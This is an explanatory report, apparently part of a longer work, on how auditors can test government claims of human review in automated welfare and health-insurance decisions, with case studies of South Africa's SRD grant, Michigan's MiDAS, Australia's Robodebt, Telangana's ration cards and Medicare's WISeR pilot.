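South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant is one of the largest benefits that people could apply for only online. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults under 60 with little or no money. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. The High Court judgment *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes how the system worked.

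Regulations of April 2022 required applicants to use an electronic platform. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checked each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checked with the applicant's bank whether the money received that month exceeded the income limit, later set at R624. If the results differed, the bank check prevailed. Applicants could appeal a refusal only online, within 90 days, and could not add new evidence.

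The checks were often weak evidence of whether an applicant was poor. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit might be a loan or money held for someone else. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the system can't capture how people with informal livelihoods live. The judgment describes database matching rather than machine learning, but an auditor would have the same trouble finding the people who are missing.

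Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was about 69% in both months, so an auditor who sampled only applications would have seen hardly any change in it, although nearly eight million fewer people had applied. The online-only rule can't explain the whole fall, because the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. A later settlement raised the limit to R624.

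The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala found the online-only rule unconstitutional and ordered the government to let people apply at SASSA's offices as well. He also struck down the database and bank checks and the ban on new evidence in appeals. He noted that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable, and that applicants had given undisputed evidence that SASSA refused them without checking why their names were in the databases. He concluded that the government was using the barriers to save money.

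The government denied this. It argued that online applications and bank checks prevent fraud, that converting offices for a slower procedure would be unreasonable, and that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or their chief. Twala replied that some people in remote areas have no network and others can't use a computer. But the government conceded that appeals were too narrow.

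At South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, the government's lawyers pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why the offices of the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) couldn't help people who can't afford a cellphone. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that about 15 million people were on the system, and that the department's lawyer said human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis".

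The argument about paralysis has some force. At four minutes a case, the quickest pace observed at the fictional agency, reviewing 15 million people every month would take about 8,300 full-time caseworkers. But SASSA was paying about 8.5 million of those people. Reviewing only the other 6.5 million would take about 3,600 caseworkers, and fewer if staff reviewed only cases where an applicant disputed a database match or a deposit. The High Court's order to accept applications at offices doesn't require monthly human reviews.

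The government had earlier estimated that 18.3 million people of eligible age had incomes below the limit. If that figure is still about right, at least 3.3 million of them aren't on the system, even if everyone on it has an income below the limit. Some may not want the grant or may receive another one. An auditor who sampled SASSA's records could learn nothing about the people who aren't on the system.

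The appeals record is just as hard to interpret. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the applicants' claim that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. People who appealed couldn't submit a new document to explain a deposit, so most would probably have failed even if the refusal was wrong. An agency therefore can't use the 99% as proof that its refusals were correct. A 2021 report that the applicants cited in the High Court had suggested a similar rate of wrongful exclusion, 35%, but inferred it from the age of the unemployment data instead of checking individual refusals.

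Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court reserved its judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before it completes a permanent replacement.

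## What have past checks of public services found?

Outside investigators and the agencies themselves have checked several automated public services after people complained of wrong decisions. Among the best documented are Michigan's unemployment system, two Australian welfare systems and a food-ration system in the Indian state of Telangana. The Michigan and Australian systems followed fixed rules that people had written, and only Telangana's is commonly described as AI. Auditors can learn from all four because an agency can overstate human review whatever software it uses.

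### How Michigan's MiDAS found fraud

Michigan launched the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in late 2013 to run its unemployment insurance. The state's technology department described the system as designed to operate without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a lawsuit by people whom the state had accused of fraud. MiDAS looked for mismatches between the wages employers reported and what claimants had declared, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the rules treated this as deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if she denied giving false information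 on purpose. MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could intercept her tax refunds.

The agency wrote these rules, which it called logic trees. The judge remarked that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

The agency demanded $34,475 from the lead plaintiff, including a $28,380 penalty. She had not answered a questionnaire that MiDAS posted to her online account ten months after her benefits ended.

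In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) quotes the agency's new claim that trained staff investigate and decide every fraud case. For the earlier period, the agency separated the cases the computer had decided alone from those in which staff had taken some part, which gives auditors a rare chance to compare the two.

### The state's own review

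Michigan first re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud. It found no fraud in 20,965 (93%) of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). STPP (2024), a public policy programme at the University of Michigan, gives 93% as the system's error rate, but that figure covers only the re-examined cases, which were 42% of those flagged.

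The full review ended in August 2017. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the review covered 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. SBAM, the state's small business association, gives the total number of reversals.

| Who decided the case | Cases re-examined | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
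|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| The computer opened the case and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | 43,928 |

(The two approximate figures add up to slightly more than the total because the agency rounded the percentages.)

The second row is the most relevant to claims of human review. The agency could truthfully have said that an investigator was involved in each of those cases, but it later withdrew nearly half of the findings.

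The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal doesn't mean that the person owed nothing. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court settlement later added $20 million, according to STPP.

### Did investigators halve the error rate?

Human involvement may not explain the drop from 85% to 44%. The cases were not assigned to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

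Suppose that 95% of fraud findings were wrong when the claimant hadn't answered the questionnaire and 35% were wrong when she had, whether the computer or an investigator made the decision. If the questionnaire was unanswered in 83% of the computer's cases but only 15% of the investigators' cases, the reversal rates would be 85% and 44%, even though the investigators had made no difference. Unanswered questionnaires could plausibly explain the gap because, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant.

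The boundary between the groups also moved. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 of roughly 50,000 cases as having "some level of staff involvement". By August the total had grown by a quarter to 62,784, but the group with human involvement had shrunk to 22,589 cases, described as referred to an investigator. The agency didn't explain the change in its August announcement. Counting any staff action as involvement gives a larger group than counting only referrals to an investigator.

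By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. Its announcement that month, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, gives reasons for the reversals.

| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals | Could a careful reviewer have avoided the error? |
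|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | Only by departing from the agency's practice |
| The claimant gave new information | 15% | Perhaps, by trying harder to reach her |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Only by waiting for it |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% | Probably, since fraud required an overpayment |
| The appeals office returned the case | 0.5% | Unclear |

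The averaging spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly across its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her wages of $500 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed using averaging to show that someone had worked in a particular week.

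Without the reversals due to averaging, the rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%, assuming those findings had no other fault. Much of the problem therefore came from a bad rule that staff applied, not necessarily from careless reading. A reviewer who must follow the same rule as the software will repeat its mistakes.

In the re-examination, the agency reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied week-by-week figures. It admitted that employers often didn't cooperate, so some of the reversed findings may have been correct. This default favoured claimants, unlike the one in MiDAS, which had counted their failure to respond against them. The agency was also checking its own work, and it didn't say in its announcements whether the second reviewers could see the original decision.

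### What the case log showed

The lawsuit produced better evidence of who had made the decisions. MiDAS recorded each stage of a case and who had moved it to the next one. The word "batch" beside a stage meant that the software had made the change. Staff could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, and if they did, the file would show an edit.

One plaintiff had three fraud findings against her. An employee's account had opened the cases, but the log listed "batch" beside the decisions. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the decisions. The judge noted that the witness hadn't addressed the "batch" entries or the fact that the stages had changed within several seconds. Another agency witness said examiners had made the finding against the lead plaintiff, but had not seen the screen that listed the stages of her case.

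An auditor could run the same check on all 22,589 cases that the agency said it had referred to an investigator, counting how many have "batch" beside the decision. Even a low count wouldn't show that the reviews were meaningful, because staff who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as the software. These trees required a finding of fraud if the claimant hadn't replied.

The software companies argued that the plaintiffs couldn't sue them because MiDAS had not decided the cases entirely by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument, holding that the mandatory logic trees and the poor notice to claimants were enough for the lawsuit to continue, whether or not an employee had taken part in the decisions.

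A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the state to have an examiner review each recommended decision. But its proposal would have required a manager's approval only when the examiner disagreed with the system. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because doing so seemed too harsh on claimants. Under those conditions, examiners could easily have ended up routinely approving the system's recommendations.

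The ruling is limited evidence because it concerned five people who had chosen to sue, and the court decided only that their case could go on. The plaintiff with the three "batch" findings admitted misreporting her wages but called it a mistake, and she later signed a settlement admitting fraud. Even if software alone decided her case, the result may have been defensible.

### What Michigan's Auditor General checked

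The state's Auditor General published two relevant audits in 2016. The first covered appeals. According to FOX 17, judges upheld 8% of the agency's fraud findings and 21% of its other decisions. The other 92% of fraud findings include cases that judges dismissed or sent back, so 92% isn't an error rate. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit and had begun carrying out most of the recommendations.

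The Michigan Talent Investment Agency later reported that judges had reversed or modified 41% of decisions in the year to September 2016. That seems much better than the earlier figure, but it covers every kind of case and counts only reversals and modifications. Neither figure includes the many people who never appealed.

For the second audit, the Auditor General examined 60 of the 60,324 fraud findings that the agency issued between October 2013 and March 2015. Gerdes (2016) quotes the results in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*. In 46 of the 60 (76.7%), the claimant had not answered and the agency could have tried harder to reach them. The agency had met the state and federal requirements for contacting these people, but had not warned them that failing to answer would count as fraud.

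The 46 findings concerned only 22 people. A random draw from 60,324 findings would hardly ever pick the same person twice, so the auditors probably chose claimants and read all the findings about each one. If findings about one person always share the same result, and each person in the sample had about two, the 60 findings provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. If the auditors also chose the claimants at random, the 95% confidence interval for the 76.7% runs from about 59% to 88%. This range is wide, but even its lower limit indicates a widespread problem.

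The auditors also criticized decisions in cases where people had replied. A claimant could deny giving false information on purpose, explain that she had needed the money, and still receive a finding of fraud. The agency agreed that its decisions should state the facts and reasons behind them, and said that staff now investigated and decided such cases.

The audit figures don't separate the computer's decisions from those of staff, so they can't confirm the difference between 85% and 44%. The state's later review didn't test the promise that trained staff decide every fraud case, because it covered only cases up to August 2015. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer finds.

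Michigan replaced MiDAS with a new system, MiUI, in November 2026. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in 2022 that it had chosen the consulting firm Deloitte to build the replacement (*Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*). In *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, Briscoe (2026) reports that officials want to automate standard procedures so that staff can give complex claims more individual attention. An auditor would want to know what makes a claim complex, and whether a claimant can still receive a fraud finding that no person decided.

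### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged people's income, but over a year instead of a quarter. It began in 2015 and used fixed arithmetic, not machine learning.

The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes how the government removed much of the investigative work that compliance officers used to do. Before the scheme, officers used a mismatch between tax records and declared income as a reason to investigate. They could ask the person for payslips, and could ask the employer if the person had none. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the department calculated a debt from their average income.

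Officials defended Robodebt by saying that the department had matched data and averaged income for years. This was partly true, but officers had previously made inquiries that the scheme dropped. An auditor who hears that a method "hasn't changed" should therefore ask which checks used to accompany it. An auditor of Robodebt could have sampled debts from before and after 2015 and counted the files that contained a payslip or an employer's reply.

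The Royal Commission worked from internal documents and the testimony of more than 100 witnesses, which suited its task of finding out who had known what. It didn't estimate an error rate from a random sample of debts. The best-known totals come from a class action over the government's unlawful claims of more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Some of them may have owed something, but an average couldn't establish how much. The government conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. After the Commission reported, the government accepted its recommendations in full or in principle.

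### Cancelled payments in the Targeted Compliance Framework

In the Australian job-seeker system described earlier, officials decided only whether a person had a reasonable excuse, and the software then cancelled the payment under a fixed rule. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the fault by comparing the steps the amended law required with the steps the system carried out.

This method didn't need a sample of files, because the review step was missing from every cancellation of this type. None of the 964 people had the decision to stop their payment reviewed.

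To find out how many of the 964 people would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances, somebody would have to consider each person's circumstances for the first time, using evidence that may be years old. Nobody can work this out from the Ombudsman's count, and re-examining the old decisions wouldn't help because no official made them.

### Samagra Vedika and the cancelled ration cards

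Telangana's Samagra Vedika system links records about a household from many government databases. The software must determine whether records with similar names and addresses belong to the same person. Officials then apply fixed criteria, such as car ownership, to decide who is too well off for subsidised food. Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 on a widow whose family had lost its ration card because the records wrongly showed her husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner.

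The state cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, and defended this by saying the households were ineligible. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check cancelled cards in the field. If officials had visited each household before cancelling its card, the later checks should have led them to restore very few.

According to Al Jazeera, the state received 491,899 applications for re-verification and had processed 205,734 of them by July 2022. It found 15,471 households eligible, which is 7.5% of the applications processed and 0.8% of all 1.86 million cancellations.

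Neither percentage is the error rate. People who knew they were ineligible had little reason to apply, which would make the 7.5% too high for cancellations as a whole. But families who had moved away or never heard about the re-verification didn't apply either, and more than half of the applications were still waiting, so the 0.8% is too low. Some households may also have become poorer since they lost their cards. Visiting the households in a random sample of all the cancelled cards would have given a better estimate.

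These figures concern eligibility and don't show how many of the original cancellations followed a field visit. An auditor would have to establish that from dated visit reports and interviews with the households.

### Sampling the human reviews themselves

None of the checks described here drew a random sample of cases and tested whether a named person had examined each file before the decision took effect. Michigan's Auditor General came closest, but looked mainly at contact with claimants and the grounds for the findings. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) describe a "dearth of research and guidance" on what human oversight of AI should look like in practice, and say existing research does not concretely establish which oversight methods suit public benefits.

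The four cases also can't show how common such failures are, since they became well known because something had gone badly wrong. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) complains that critics keep returning to MiDAS and argues that researchers need to study a wider range of government tools. He has a point, particularly about newer AI. An investigator can read a fixed rule and work out what it does to everyone it covers, as the Ombudsman did. But a language model that summarises medical evidence may make a different mistake in each file, so an auditor has to check a sample of files.

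The table sets out what each check counted.

| System and type of software | Method | Denominator | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, fixed rules | State's first re-examination | 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases | No fraud in 93% |
| MiDAS, decided by computer alone | State's full re-examination | 40,195 cases without an appeal | 85% reversed |
| MiDAS, referred to an investigator | State's full re-examination | 22,589 cases without an appeal | 44% reversed |
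| MiDAS, all fraud findings | Auditor General's sample | 60 of 60,324 findings | Inadequate efforts to reach the claimant in 76.7% |
| MiDAS, plaintiffs' cases | Court examination of case logs and testimony | Five people who sued | Agency witness credited an examiner where the log said "batch" |
| Robodebt, fixed rules | Royal Commission's documents and witnesses | The whole scheme, without a random sample of debts | Government removed checks that officers used to make |
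| Targeted Compliance Framework, fixed rules | Ombudsman's comparison of the law with the system | 964 people with cancelled payments | Nobody made the decision that the law required |
| Samagra Vedika, record matching described as AI, with fixed criteria | Re-verification ordered by the Supreme Court | 205,734 processed applications | 7.5% found eligible |

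## Can Medicare's promise of clinician review be checked?

An auditor could test a current claim of human review by checking a random sample of decisions from WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, started the pilot on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to continue it until the end of 2031.

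In each state, one technology company uses AI and clinicians to judge whether Medicare should pay for about a dozen kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS chose treatments it considers prone to fraud, waste or overuse.

### From request to refusal

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a spinal injection. She can ask for prior authorisation, a decision made before the treatment. She sends the medical records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare's claims. CMS expects the company to answer within three days. If the company refuses, she can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. She can also treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare, but the contractor will deny the claim. She or the patient can then appeal.

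The doctor may also skip prior authorisation and treat the patient first. The contractor then holds her bill while the company asks for the records and decides whether Medicare should pay. CMS calls this pre-payment review.

### The two promises

In its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS makes a separate promise of human review for each route. For prior authorisation, every "non-affirmation" (refusal) "must undergo a medical review" by an appropriately licensed clinician or clinical reviewer. For claims without prior authorisation, a clinician or clinical reviewer "conducts medical review for each pre-payment review claim". This second promise covers claims that the company lets Medicare pay as well as those it rejects.

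The promise of clinician review does not cover approvals of prior authorisation requests. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), which invited companies to apply, states that the review requirement "does not apply to affirmations". Software may therefore approve a request on its own, and CMS wants it to do so wherever possible.

CMS has worded the promise about refusals in more than one way. The payment document requires the clinician to "confirm" that a request fails the coverage rules, which would allow software to propose the refusal. But CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that any recommendation against approval "will be made by an appropriately licensed human clinician, not a machine". If software marks a request "refuse" and a nurse confirms it, the first wording may be true and the second false. The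 auditor should ask CMS which wording it stands by, which licences count as appropriate, and who qualifies as a "clinical reviewer".

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the companies' operating manual, describes several outcomes that an auditor might otherwise misclassify.

| What happens | Does CMS promise clinician review? |
|---|---|
| The company approves prior authorisation | No |
| The company refuses prior authorisation | Yes |
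| The company approves one procedure in a request and refuses another (possible since 6 April 2026) | Yes, for the refused procedure |
| The company dismisses a request as a duplicate, incomplete or outside the pilot | No, and nobody reviews medical necessity |
| The doctor bills without prior authorisation and sends the records | Yes, whether Medicare pays or not |
| The doctor bills without prior authorisation and sends no records within 45 days | Yes as worded, but the guide has the contractor deny the claim without a medical review |
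| The doctor bills after a refusal | No second review; the contractor denies the claim |
| An exempt doctor, with at least 90% of past requests approved, bills Medicare | No; the company checks at most ten of her claims a year |

Companies may also refuse a request because of technical errors. The promise covers "every" refusal, so an auditor should include these.

### What the companies earn

A company earns money only from refusals. For a refused prior authorisation, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends when a patient has the treatment. It reduces that amount by the percentage of claims that its contractors were already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, and pays the company 25% of the rest. A low quality score reduces the payment by 5% or 10%.

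Suppose Medicare spends an average of $4,000 on a treatment, and the contractors used to deny 3% of claims for it. The company then earns $4,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $970 for each refusal, or $873 with the worst quality score.

CMS argues that other rules discourage wrong refusals. The company pays for every review, including unlimited resubmissions, but gets at most one payment for the same patient, doctor and treatment within 120 days. It loses that payment if it approves a resubmission within the 120 days or if an appeal succeeds. CMS can also withhold payments or remove an inaccurate company from the pilot.

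The threat of an appeal is limited because an appeal requires a denied claim. If the patient goes without the injection after a refusal, nobody bills Medicare, so there is no claim to appeal. If resubmissions and appeals reversed 40% of a company's wrong refusals, the company would still earn an average of $582 per wrong refusal, before the cost of the extra reviews.

These payments don't give a company much reason to skip clinician review altogether. If a clinician costs $150 an hour and takes ten minutes, the review costs $25, which is little compared with $970. The company has a stronger reason to want clinicians who confirm refusals quickly and seldom overturn them. An auditor should therefore check how carefully clinicians review cases, as well as whether they review them at all.

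### What CMS collects and checks

In its request for applications, CMS lists data that companies may have to report:

- the numbers of approvals and refusals
- the time taken to reach a decision
- the number of resubmissions
- the number of refusals that the company later reversed

CMS also planned to track appeals and survey doctors and patients. An auditor could use these figures to help define the population, but not to identify a reviewer. The time to a decision includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long a clinician spent on the file.

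CMS audits whether the companies' decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, and the results affect the companies' quality scores. But checking whether a decision was correct can't establish who reviewed the case. Suppose software refuses 1,000 requests without any clinician involved, and 950 of the refusals are correct. An auditor who checks a random 100 will find about 95 correct, the same result as if clinicians had read every file and made the same decisions. A company whose clinicians reviewed every case could also fail the audit if they misread the rules.

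The agency may also audit each company's compliance with its agreement once a year, and it expects annual attestations. An audit could check whether clinicians reviewed the refusals, but the request for applications doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

The participant guide doesn't require a company to record the reviewer's name or the time spent on a case. For prior authorisation, it requires a "detailed explanation" in each refusal letter, but not the name of the person who wrote it. For pre-payment review, the company must send the contractor a "medical review log" with its conclusion, for use in audits, but the guide doesn't list what the log must contain.

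Stricter rules may exist in the participation agreements, which take precedence over the guide, or in the separate Data Reporting Guide, which covers audits and quality measures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has published both. An auditor should search them before concluding that the companies have no duty to record who reviewed a case.

### The records released in September and October

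EFF requested documents about the pilot in January 2026 (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2026), as part of an effort to make government documents widely available, and sued CMS in March. The lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages, which EFF published on 8 September. Cohen's accompanying article, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), describes delays, refusals and reports of harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia's *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages on 27 October.

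Two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. One request in the pilot went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio wrote that patients waited in pain.

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters from CMS to four companies, which were included in the October release. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later, it wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. On 17 March, it told Virtix about complaints of blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the pilot's guidance. CMS also threatened to withhold payments from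 Innovaccer, the Ohio company, which had missed an extended deadline to open its online portal.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and said the problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process". It said it was meeting the deadlines as of 28 February. Hanson found no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer in the release. He also asked CMS for comment, but the article contains no response. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal health officials have defended prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs.

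Neither EFF's September post nor Hanson's article cites a record that shows whether a clinician reviewed any particular refusal. Zyter's reply comes closest, but it is the company's own assurance. A blank letter gives the auditor no written explanation to check against the file, but a clinician may still have read the file carefully before a faulty template produced the letter. Virtix Health's many refusals don't show whether clinicians reviewed them either. The company promises in *WISeR*, its guide for doctors, that qualified clinicians review all refusals.

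The figure of 20,000 refusals does allow a rough capacity check. Reviewing them at an assumed ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours. Nine or ten full-time clinicians could do that in three months if each spent six hours a day on reviews. The promise is therefore feasible if the two companies had that many clinicians between them, which an auditor could check from their payrolls.

One document shows that, about a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every prior authorisation request automatically until the software was ready. This is compatible with the promise, which doesn't cover approvals. But an auditor can't test whether clinicians review refusals during a period when the company makes none, so the auditor should choose a later period.

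### Which decisions to include

An auditor could examine two populations of decisions that the companies issued from July to September 2026, after they had time to fix the early faults. The first covers every refusal of prior authorisation, including partial refusals, technical refusals and refusals of resubmitted requests. The second covers every claim that went through pre-payment review, whether or not Medicare paid it.

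Innovaccer's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), a presentation to Ohio doctors on 11 August, shows why the auditor needs a precise count. The company had logged 45,000 cases since May. It reported dismissing about 22%, waiting for medical records on 15% and approving 80%. These shares add up to 117%, so the 80% must refer to a smaller group. If Innovaccer approved 80% of the cases it had neither dismissed nor left waiting for records, it refused about 5,700. The presentation doesn't separate prior authorisation from pre-payment review.

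The auditor should build both lists from the regional contractors' records, because the companies don't control those records. Medicare's claims system gives each prior authorisation request a tracking number, and the contractors hold the suspended claims. But a request that a doctor sends straight to the company gets a tracking number only after the company reports it to the contractor. The auditor should therefore also ask a random sample of clinics for their own lists of requests and look for any without a number.

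Dismissals need a separate check, because Innovaccer dismissed 22% of requests, or about 9,900 cases. Many of these dismissals may be legitimate, for example because the treatment isn't in the pilot. Checking a random sample of 59 dismissals from each company would probably show whether staff or software often dismiss requests that a clinician should have reviewed.

Auditors also need to group claims denied for lack of records separately. Innovaccer reported high volumes of returned mail and said it no longer accepts medical records by post. If a request for records never reaches the clinic, the 45 days can run out and the contractor can deny the claim without a clinician seeing the file.

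### How many to check

The six companies and two promises make 12 groups. Checking 299 random cases from each group is enough to detect a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. That comes to 3,588 cases, or about 1,200 hours of work at 20 minutes a file.

Within each group, the auditor should divide the sample among the treatments in proportion to the number of cases for each. Clinicians may review spinal injections differently from nerve stimulators, and a company may have a specialist for one but not the other. Sampling 299 cases for every combination of company, treatment and promise would be too expensive, since there could be up to 156 combinations if there are 13 treatments. The auditor can check every case for a rare treatment and draw a larger sample where the first results look suspicious, reporting these extra cases separately.

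### Records and interviews

| Record | Where to get it | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking numbers and suspended claims | Regional contractor | Whether the list of decisions is complete |
| The software's output, with its time and version | Company | What the clinician saw, and whether software proposed the refusal |
| Logins and the times when someone opened each document | Company | Whether a clinician opened the file before the decision |
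| Licence and specialty on the date of review | State licensing board | Whether the reviewer was qualified |
| Refusal letter | The clinic that received it | When the company sent it, and whether its reasons fit the file |
| Medical review log | Regional contractor, for pre-payment review | Whether the company's records have changed since |
| Clinicians' paid hours | Payroll | Whether they had time for the reviews |

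The contractor's copy of the medical review log is useful because the company can't alter it later. The participant guide has no matching rule for refusals of prior authorisation, so the auditor should copy the companies' logs of those refusals as soon as the audit period ends.

The auditor should interview clinicians soon after some new refusals and ask whether they can change the software's answer and whether they are under pressure to confirm refusals. The auditor can also ask doctors whether they discussed resubmitted requests with a clinician. Their answers would be independent evidence about the resubmissions, but not about the first refusals.

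For each company, specialists doing the blind re-review could decide 50 requests that the software had advised refusing, including those a clinician later approved. The 300 cases, weighted by each company's volume, would give an estimate of how often the software is wrong and a rough idea of how often clinicians catch its errors. Fifty cases are too few for a firm conclusion about any one company.

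### What would refute the promises

A single refusal of prior authorisation would disprove the first promise if the evidence showed that the company issued it before any clinician had reviewed it. For instance, the log might show that software sent the refusal two seconds after the records arrived, and the company might have no other evidence of a review. The refusal would also disprove the promise if the reviewer lacked an appropriate licence. A single pre-payment claim that the company decided without a clinician would disprove the second promise, even if Medicare paid the bill.

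Neither an automatic approval of prior authorisation nor a wrong refusal that a clinician had reviewed would refute either promise. If the company can't produce a record of who reviewed a case, the promise is unsubstantiated for that case, but not refuted. Denials for lack of records belong on a separate line of the report. CMS's promise covers "each" claim and makes no exception for these denials, though CMS could reasonably reply that a clinician can't review records that never arrived.

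Even if all 299 sampled refusals had a timely clinician review, a company that refused 10,000 requests in the period could still have refused almost 100 of them without a timely review.

### Will the pilot continue?

Congress hasn't settled WISeR's future. In May, the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice that launched the pilot before the notice took effect. In June, Democrats asked CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate defeated an attempt to end the pilot in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

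A U.S. House committee approved a bill in June that would bar federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled. According to Hanson, Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot. If they succeed, an auditor could still check whether the promises were kept for the 2026 decisions, but only if CMS orders the companies to preserve their logs before they close their systems.

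## Who can obtain the records needed for an audit?

An audit of WISeR would need records that six companies hold, and most people who might want to check the pilot have no right to see them. Auditors of other public services face similar obstacles. How much they can learn about human review depends on their legal powers, what the agency had to record, and whether the logs still exist when the audit begins.

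### What different checkers can demand

The table shows the usual position. Powers vary by country, so an auditor should read the relevant statute before planning the work.

| Checker | Case files | Raw logs | Interviews with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Usually | Usually, if the agency holds them | Usually | Yes, without personal details |
| Inspector general | Yes, within the agency | Yes, within the agency | Usually, for current employees | Usually, sometimes with redactions |
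| Data-protection regulator | Yes | Yes, including a contractor's | Depends on national law | Often a decision or summary |
| Ombudsman | Usually, during an investigation | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Court | If relevant to the dispute | If relevant to the dispute | Yes, under oath | The judgment, but not most of the documents |
| Contracted auditor | If the contract or a law allows it | If the contract or a law allows it | If the contract or a law allows it | Often only through the client |
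| Journalist or campaigner | Rarely, without the person's consent | Rarely | Only with people who volunteer | Yes |

Audit offices and inspectors general have some of the best access, as the inspections of US veterans' hospitals showed. Inspectors general in US federal agencies can also subpoena documents from companies, so the one responsible for Medicare could demand the WISeR companies' logs even if CMS had never collected them.

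Auditors with good access to records may still not test a claim of human review. Brand and colleagues describe a framework that the Dutch Court of Audit has used on government algorithms. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics, but an auditor could examine all five without sampling any human reviews.

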